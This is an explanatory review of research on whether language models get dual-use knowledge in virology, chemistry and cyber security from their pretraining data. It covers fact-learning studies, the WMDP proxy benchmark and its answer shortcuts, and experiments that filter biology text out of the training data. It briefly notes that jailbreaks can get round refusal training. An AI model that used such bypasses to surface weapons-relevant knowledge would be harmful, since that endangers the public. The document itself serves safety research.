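# Pretraining corpora as the origin of hazardous scientific knowledge in language models

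## What does it mean to say that hazardous knowledge comes from the pretraining corpus?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that comes mostly from the web and can run to trillions of tokens. Such corpora contain a great deal of science, and models can answer questions about virology, toxic chemistry and computer security. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. On one account, models get nearly all of their dual-use knowledge from the corpus and very little from the training that follows.

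If that is right, a developer who can identify the documents that contain the knowledge can count or remove them before paying for the training run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists three options for a model whose parameters anyone can download: restrict access to a capability, remove it after pretraining, or prevent it from developing. Only the third produces a model that never had the knowledge. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's filtering experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, argues for prevention because a model that is ignorant of the subject is of little use to an attacker, even with all its safeguards removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes some kinds of training data as disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities, but says that filtering huge datasets is costly and error-prone.

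### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token in the corpus more probable given the tokens before it. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or about 410 million English web documents.

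Midtraining, also known as annealing, is shorter and uses text that developers pick for its quality or subject. O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion tokens. Half came from web pages the model had not yet seen, 23% from academic papers, 7% from Wikipedia and about 20% from instruction-style material such as questions with answers. They included more science than usual because they wanted an unfiltered model that did well on biology questions. These two stages produce the base model.

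Everything after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. O'Brien and colleagues skipped post-training because their tests did not require a chatbot. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining used 100 billion, and an extra stage for long documents used another 50 or 100 billion. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9, including running the same stage several times with different settings.

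The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, fewer than the hundreds to thousands that *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives as the norm for recent production systems.

The stages are also no longer clearly separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how MiniCPM's midtraining mixed ordinary pretraining text with fine-tuning data. So a model may well see a fact in question-and-answer form before post-training begins. The claim about the pretraining corpus must therefore include midtraining text, or it would depend on how each developer divides the stages.

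### Knowledge, skill and propensity

Whether a model helps someone do harm depends on its knowledge, skill and propensity. Knowledge here means the facts and written procedures that the model can reproduce unaided, such as what a protein does or the steps of a laboratory protocol. Skill is the ability to do something with them, such as working out why an experiment failed or operating a piece of software. Propensity is the model's readiness to help. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its propensity but can leave its knowledge intact, so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal, can still get the answer.

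The claim about the corpus concerns knowledge, and there is some evidence that knowledge depends on particular documents in a way that skill does not. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. For factual questions, the models relied on specific and infrequent documents. For reasoning questions, they relied less on any single document, and the same documents tended to matter for different problems that called for the same method. (The "procedural knowledge" in the title means general methods like these, which count as skill here, while the text of a lab protocol counts as knowledge.) If only a few documents contain a fact, a developer has a fair chance of finding them, but there is no comparable set of documents to remove for the ability to reason.

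Propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, also seem to be different. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, and that it fails on propensities because a model can be rude or compliant without any precise information. They propose this hypothesis to reconcile their results with other groups' less encouraging ones.

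### Origin as a counterfactual

To say that a model's knowledge comes from some text is to make a counterfactual claim: without this text, and with all else equal, the model would not know this. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a quantity that one can measure. For a training document $x$ they define

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]$$

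Here $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on it, and $M$ is how accurately that model predicts the tokens of the document $x$. The left-hand term averages $M$ over models trained on the document, and the right-hand term averages it over models that were not. A large difference means the model can predict the document only because it was trained on it.

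To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. An unusual news text in capital letters scored 0.65. A website's templated stock-options notice scored 0.04, because the data contained so many near-copies that removing one made hardly any difference.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the definition to hazardous knowledge one document at a time. If forty papers report the same finding, each of them scores close to zero, and it would be absurd to conclude that the finding came from none of them. The sensible unit is the whole set of documents $T$ on a subject. For a test question $q$ and a full corpus $D$, the quantity of interest is then

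$$M(A(D),q) - M(A(D \setminus T),q)$$

that is, accuracy after training on everything minus accuracy after training on everything except $T$.

Keeping "all else equal" also takes care, because filtering shortens the corpus, and a model trained on less text may be worse in general. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of the remaining text, so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens.

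If the corpus contains the relevant text and the model knows its contents, that is only weak evidence for the counterfactual. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains text on nearly every published subject, so the text would probably be there whether or not it was the source. The model might have learned the fact in post-training or inferred it from related material. Influence functions give somewhat stronger evidence, but they estimate the effect of removing a document without removing it, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that found such estimates computationally demanding and fragile.

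Strong evidence comes from removing the text, training a new model from scratch and comparing it with the original. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford (2026) did it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Such experiments are expensive. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* came under a $476,000 compute contract, and the models were well short of the state of the art, so training 400 of them would be impractical. The companies that could afford larger experiments have published little. According to EleutherAI, some report filtering their data for safety, but none had described its methods, how much data it removed, or the measured effect on capabilities.

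### Measuring what a model knows

Both sides of that comparison require a test, but a public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Researchers therefore test proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to the hazardous kind. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with specialists for over $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cyber security. The question writers targeted knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of something hazardous, and removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology, while O'Brien and colleagues used a biology set of 1,273.

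To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, a kind of further training meant to remove the knowledge. This is some evidence that the proxy is good, but it covers only two models and one unlearning method.

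A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The cyber part also tests some skill, since a number of its questions require reasoning about source code.

With four options, random guessing gets 25%. The above-chance score subtracts this:

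$$\text{above-chance score} = \text{accuracy} - 25 \text{ percentage points}$$

Subtracting the 25% expected from chance makes a drop in accuracy look larger. If removing some text lowers a model's accuracy from 45% to 35%, its raw score falls by less than a quarter. Its score above chance falls from 20 points to 10, so the model has lost half of the knowledge the test could detect.

A model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on WMDP without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They then gave three existing models the four options without the question, and the models picked the correct one 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

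O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also used a cloze test, which never shows the model the list of options. The model gets the question, and the tester computes how probable it finds each candidate answer $a$ on its own, averaged over the answer's $n$ tokens so that long and short answers compete fairly:

$$\mathrm{score}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

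The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Random guessing would still score 25%, but the model can no longer compare the options and pick the odd one out. Some questions make no sense in this form (an answer like "both A and C" refers to a list that isn't shown), and removing them left 1,076 questions.

The choice of test makes a large difference even for a single model. These are the biology results for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, with the longest-answer trick for comparison:

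| Test | Accuracy | Above-chance score |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longest answer, all questions | 46% | 21 points |
| Unfiltered model, all questions | 52.8% | 27.8 points |
| Unfiltered model, robust questions | 43.2% | 18.2 points |
| Unfiltered model, cloze test | 36.3% | 11.3 points |

On the full set, the model beats the trick by less than seven points. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap between the rows, though. The questions that models can guess may also be easier, and the cloze test is harder in general because it depends on the exact wording of each answer. The robust set isn't completely clean either, because it still includes questions that two of the three models guessed correctly. Comparisons between models on the same test are much more reliable than any single score.

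A model can also score low because it is unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, which could happen if a filter removed quiz-like text along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, screened to exclude biology research terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model scored lower because it lacked knowledge of the subject. Refusals can also lower a chatbot's score, but these base models had no refusal training.

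### Rival explanations

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training elicits it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sets out to define this hypothesis more precisely. Alternatively, post-training could add the hazardous knowledge, since developers fine-tune models on large sets of written answers, some of them on scientific subjects. In that case, a base model should do poorly on the cloze test and its finished version much better, and filtering the pretraining corpus alone would achieve little.

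A model that reasons well and understands ordinary biology might also be able to infer some dual-use knowledge that was not in its pretraining corpus. If so, removing hazardous documents should become less effective as models get better at reasoning, and a filtered model should perform better when it can reason before answering. A short multiple-choice test on a base model would probably not detect this ability.

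Finally, the model might look the answer up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. This is compatible with the claim that the knowledge in a model's parameters comes from the pretraining corpus. But it limits what a developer can predict from the corpus, because the model can also draw on other text.

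## How does a model learn a fact from text, and how often must it see it?

During pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. If a batch mentions a fact, the model becomes a little more likely to produce that fact. Thousands of later batches on other subjects then change the same parameters, and part of the gain fades. If the fact keeps recurring, preferably in different words, the gains can build up faster than they fade.

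The main ideas about how models learn facts from text come from studies published between 2022 and 2024, on models that are small or old by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined these ideas, mainly by showing that learning can be abrupt.

### Small gains that fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. To ensure the facts were new to the model, they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on its original data, inserting the passages into some of the batches, which held about 4 million tokens each. Forty passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times, word for word, at intervals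 of 100 batches. The last forty also appeared ten times, but were reworded each time. The model then trained on 1,500 batches of ordinary text.

Each passage came with 15 sentences for the model to complete. Five were copied from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several of the passage's statements. After every batch, Chang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the right ending. The log probability jumped soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one, but over ten exposures the gains added up. The gains were largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements.

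The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that large corpora help because they contain more facts and repeat them more often, not because the model learns faster.

Forgetting followed a regular curve. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ batches after its peak, then

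$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 is the one that fits its other figures. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, $a$ was 0.23 when the passages varied in wording and the test was a paraphrase. The model therefore lost about 23% of its original gain with each tenfold increase in elapsed batches. It lost about as much between batch 10 and batch 100 as it would between batch 1,000 and batch 10,000.

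Extending this line until $R$ reaches zero gives the gap after which none of the gain would remain. For the same passages and test, the gap is about 87 billion tokens in the larger model and 22 billion in the smaller one. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" beyond which a fact recurs too rarely for the gains to accumulate, however long training lasts. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, a gap of 87 billion tokens corresponds to about 68 evenly spaced occurrences.

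The 87 billion figure is only a rough guide because it is a long extrapolation from measurements that covered about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. The estimate also depends on the training settings. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, it fell to about 2.5 billion tokens. They also measured only probabilities and didn't check whether the model would give the fact when asked.

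### Why the wording matters

Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but the model forgot them faster, and both groups ended with about the same gain. The wording matters much more when someone asks the model a question.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. When each person had one biography in one fixed wording, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. A larger model that saw each single biography 1,350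 times did hardly any better than a small one, so greater size and repetition did not make up for the lack of varied text.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed version of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time before the word just ahead of the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the details that came earlier in the text, which a question giving only the person's name does not supply. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions, the classifier could recover nearly all six details as soon as the name had appeared. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the only detail that models often got right from a single biography, at 33%.

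A model can sometimes use a fact it has seen in only one wording. Putting the same sentences in five different orders, with no rewording, raised accuracy to 70%. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Including "celebrities" with many varied biographies also improved the model's answers about everyone else. Real corpora contain many questions and answers and many well-covered subjects, so facts in one-off texts are probably easier to retrieve there than in the experiment that gave 9.7% accuracy.

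### Rare facts in real corpora

With invented facts, researchers can control how often a model sees each one, but this doesn't establish how often a real fact has to appear. To estimate that, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of several model families.

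Accuracy rose steadily with the count. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. If accuracy rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in the number of documents $n$, these two points give

$$\text{accuracy}(n) \approx 25 + 10\log_{10}\frac{n}{10}$$

in percentage points. A "relevant" document need not contain the answer, though. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300, only 33% had enough information to answer the question. The relation then predicts the following for three facts:

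| Relevant documents | Of which contain the answer (about) | Accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 25% | Reported |
| 100 | 33 | 35% | Interpolated |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 55% | Reported as "above 55%" |

So ten more documents would raise accuracy by three points for the first fact and by less than a hundredth of a point for the last. Removing 90% of the documents would lower accuracy by ten points for either of the other two, if the pattern across different questions also holds for a single question as its documents are removed. The percentages come from a 2022 model, and a current model would do better.

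Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also ran a retraining experiment, which is closer to the counterfactual definition of origin. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus, then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents. Scores on questions that had few could not fall much, because the first model had already done badly on them.

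This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, but the second model was also slightly worse in general, because the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and it trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, which does not remove the effect of this general decline. A small decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-documented questions, but it may account for some of it.

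Facts that are rare in one corpus also tend to be rare in others. Across five corpora, including Wikipedia and C4, document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who switches to another general web corpus would therefore probably find much the same facts to be rare.

More recent work finds the same dependence on frequency. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models as they continued pretraining on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the name had appeared in the original pretraining. Models briefly learned facts about common names and then lost them, and never learned some facts about rare names. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise list rare and specialist knowledge among the areas where models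 still fail as they grow.

A model can also use frequency to answer a question correctly without having learned the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in the corpus of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. Countries with larger areas tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model could therefore do fairly well at picking the larger of two countries by choosing the name it has seen more often, without knowing the area of either.

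### How much a model can hold

A model might fail to learn a rare fact because it lacks the room to store it. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), measured storage on controlled sets of facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Storing one value out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so the model would have room for about 1.4 billion such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would nearly double that number.

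On these figures, a model of ordinary size has enough capacity to store the specialist literature of any one field. But the 2-bit figure comes from training on facts, whereas a real model also uses its parameters to predict everything else on the web.

### Why knowledge can appear suddenly

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text in different proportions and training models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but at 40% it answered about 80% of the questions on them.

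With the share of biographies held constant, accuracy also stayed near zero until models passed a certain size, then jumped above 60%. More training did not make up for a low share. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on data containing 20% biographies until it had seen each one about 3,000 times, and it still could not recall them.

Their explanation treats the model's capacity as a knapsack that training fills with whatever lowers the prediction error most. Suppose a fact makes up a fraction $f$ of the text. Each bit of capacity the model spends on it lowers the average error by about $f$. Spending the bit on general web text lowers the error by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If $M$ is the model's capacity, and the error on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, then the next bit is worth roughly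 $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The fact is worth learning only when $f$ is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A fact is worth storing only above the threshold. Below it, any capacity the fact would take up is more useful elsewhere, so the best allocation ignores the fact entirely. The biographies in the main experiments all appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together and accuracy jumped.

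The theory assumes an ideal learner that always makes the best use of its capacity, which real training does not guarantee. Still, one of its predictions held up fairly well. Gu and colleagues used the error curve for web text to predict an exponent $\alpha+1$ of 1.283, and measured 1.152 in an experiment with biographies of varying frequency. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. So if a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1,400 occurrences in some corpus to learn a fact, one with 10 billion needs about 100, and only the larger model would learn a fact that occurs 200 times. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, though the slope differed between families.

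Whether a model learns a fact can depend on how often that fact appears in the corpus. Gu and colleagues found that a model of 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. They then removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies made up the same share of the corpus as before. The model now correctly answered 37% of the questions about all 1.28 million people, even though half of those people no longer appeared in the corpus. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, each one appeared too rarely and accuracy fell back to near zero.

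Abrupt learning of individual facts is compatible with the smooth curve that Kandpal and colleagues found. Real facts differ in how often they appear and how hard they are to learn, so they cross their thresholds at different points, and the average over thousands of questions rises gradually. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about their own results: on varied text such as Wikipedia, the jump may still occur for each fact but be hard to see for the subject as a whole. A subject could therefore look unlearned in a small model even though a larger one would learn it well, which makes it harder to forecast knowledge from small test runs.

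A different kind of delay occurs before a model learns to recall individual facts at all. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also trained small models on invented biographies and found three phases. The model quickly learned which answers were common in general, such as the cities people tend to come from. It then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn who came from where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

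During the plateau, the model was learning the steps needed for recall. To retrieve a person's birth city, it has to gather the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about the person, and pick out the relevant detail. Until these steps work, training on its errors in predicting the city does little to improve what it stores about the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on, from a model that had passed the plateau. A new model trained with these patterns skipped the plateau.

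The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the frequent people help the model develop a recall mechanism that also works for rare people. This would partly explain the "celebrity" effect that Allen-Zhu and Li found. However, the rarest people appear less often in such data, so the model learns about them more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model knew about the old ones, which bears on what post-training can add.

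The plateau and the knapsack are separate explanations for sudden learning. A model gets past the plateau if it trains for long enough, but below the frequency threshold, the required training time grows so steeply that training for longer is impractical. Both results come mostly from small models and artificial text. Gu and colleagues saw the jump at 6.9 billion parameters, but nobody has measured these thresholds in a current commercial model.

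### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and work back to the training documents behind it, which is called training-data attribution. Their usual tool, the influence function, estimates how the probability of the answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$ and a training document $z$, the score is

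$$I(z,a) = \nabla \log p(a \mid q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(z)$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make the answer, or the document, more probable. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A high score means making the document more probable would also make the answer more probable.

For a large model, $H$ has far too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* later used the method to find that factual answers depend on specific documents more than reasoning does. When answers contained the same amount of information, individual documents usually had less total influence on reasoning than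 on facts. Influence also varied more between documents for factual questions, especially in the larger, 35-billion-parameter model.

However, influence scores can miss the source of a fact. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining* scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so it may by chance have missed the documents that mattered most for a given fact. This is a bigger problem for facts than for reasoning, because each fact depends on fewer documents. Near-copies can also hide a source, as they do when documents are removed one at a time, because giving slightly more weight to one of many similar papers may change the model little.

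*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges other limits. Its scores cover only pretrained models, so they can help explain how an answer became available to the model but not why a finished chatbot gave it. The patterns also changed considerably with model size, and the largest model studied was smaller than the assistant whose answers were examined. Checking the scores by retraining takes a lot of computation at this scale. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), which extends the method to later stages of training, compared the accuracy of different approximations on a model with only about 1.6 million parameters in the layers it analysed. Attribution is therefore most useful for suggesting which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

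### Rare, specialist text

None of these experiments tested hazardous science, so applying their results to it means extrapolating from trivia, invented biographies and fictional governments. The closest to specialist science is *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), in which a model could match only 22 of 800 specialist biomedical terms to their identifiers before fine-tuning. But the identifiers are arbitrary codes, so this is weak evidence about whether the model understood the terms.

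If the inference holds, a model should tend to learn findings from the hazardous parts of a science more reliably than the detailed procedures behind them. Findings that appear in reviews, textbooks and encyclopedias recur often and in varied wording, which makes them easy to learn and retrieve. A model is much less likely to retain a usable version of a detailed procedure that appears in only one paper's methods section.

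The same reasoning suggests that an imperfect filter could still work. Removing most of the documents that contain a rare fact may push it below the threshold, so that the model learns little from the rest. If thousands of documents repeat a finding, removing 90% of them might lower accuracy by only about ten points. How well filtering works should therefore depend on how often the corpus repeats the target knowledge, as well as on how much hazardous text the filter catches.

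Midtraining could make specialist facts less rare than their frequency in the whole corpus suggests. The midtraining for *Deep Ignorance* used 50 billion tokens, with a high proportion of academic papers. Chang and colleagues would expect a similar-sized model to take 87 billion tokens to lose everything it gained from seeing a fact. If forgetting works the same way in midtraining, the finished base model would keep some trace of a fact from a single midtraining document. A larger model would also need to see a fact less often to learn it, so it could learn more of the rare ones.

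Removing text from the training data may also remove scientific facts less completely than it removes birth dates. A model can't infer an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it has to guess if the date wasn't in its training data. Facts in biology and chemistry constrain one another, so a model may be able to infer a missing fact from the others.

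## What happens when dual-use biology text is removed before training?

In August 2025, two groups published experiments in which they removed weapons-related science from a corpus and trained new models on what was left. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of the corpus for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their filtered models lost between a third and all of the above-chance score on WMDP's biology questions, depending on the filter and the test. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found a loss of about a third (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Neither group saw much damage to the models' other abilities.

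### Choosing what to remove

O'Brien and colleagues had to sort about 410 million pretraining documents and 89 million midtraining documents. They began with a keyword search, which is cheap to run because it needs no GPU. To build the keyword list, they took 15,231 papers that the WMDP team had labelled as containing proxy knowledge and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract scientific terms that seldom appear in general text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Of a term's occurrences across the proxy papers and ordinary biology papers, at least 40% had to be in the proxy papers for the term to stay on the list. This left 6,178 terms.

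The search flagged every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the proxy material (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy material (precision). Precision was probably lower on the real corpus, because proxy documents made up over a third of the test set and are much rarer on the web. The list includes terms like "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of harmless text.

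A classifier can reduce these false alarms by reviewing the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text into categories, on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert labels covered only journal papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam, so the team had another model rewrite papers in these forms. They also added web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

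The classifier estimates how likely each passage is to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers preferred losing harmless text to missing the target, so they set the threshold at about 1% and discarded a document if any passage exceeded it. They also trained a model on data filtered at a 50% threshold, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the keywords had flagged. They left this model out of their comparison of filters, so it isn't clear whether such a narrow filter would have been enough.

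Building both stages of the filter and running them over the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Half of that went to generating synthetic examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25%.

The paper mainly compares a "strong" filter with a "weak" one. The strong filter removes every document the keyword list flags, in both pretraining and midtraining. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in midtraining the classifier reviews the flagged documents, which lowers the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. To keep the amount of science in midtraining about the same, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that contained keywords but had passed the classifier's review.

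### Scores with and without the text

An appendix gives results for all four combinations of the keyword list and the two-stage filter across pretraining and midtraining. MMLU is a general multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust questions | Above-chance score lost | Cloze test | Above-chance score lost | MMLU | General average |
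|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | – | 36.3% | – | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 42% | 24.4% | All | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Two-stage (weak filter) | 34.0% | 50% | 26.8% | 84% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 43% | 25.7% | 93% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 36.8% | 35% | 25.2% | 98% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze test, all four filtered models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,076 questions, the standard error near 25% is about 1.3 points, so none of the four is clearly above chance. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models lost only a third to a half of their above-chance score, and what remains is too large to be noise. The standard error there is about 1.6 points, so the differences between the filters are too small to rank them. O'Brien and colleagues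 appear to have trained one model for each combination, but four separately trained models gave similar results, so the drop is unlikely to be due to random variation in a single run.

The remaining score on the robust questions could come from knowledge in text that the filter missed. A model that knows a little may recognise the right answer in a list even if it would not produce it unaided. But some of the score probably comes from skill at taking multiple-choice tests. The filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on the questions that other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

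Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers so that the advanced biology in them was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. They hoped this would lower the scores further, but scores were more likely to rise than to fall. Since false statements should not teach a model true answers, they suspect that reading text about biology, even incorrect text, made the model better at guessing. In the second, they searched for small changes to a model's internal activations that would make it answer a set of 32 practice questions correctly. On the filtered models, the changes worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test.

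Filtering barely changed general ability. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, LAMBADA, on which scores are erratic. For example, fine-tuning the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions raised its LAMBADA score by nearly ten points. The higher average is therefore not good evidence that filtering improves a model. A loss of ordinary biology knowledge would also be hard to see in the overall MMLU score, because only four of the test's 57 subjects overlap with the filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues claim that abilities outside biology did not suffer overall.

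The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. It scored 11 points above chance on the cloze test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger model trained on far more text, scored 21 points above. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a model that would otherwise have modest knowledge close to chance on this test, but not how much a better-trained model would still know after filtering.

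### How much comes from midtraining?

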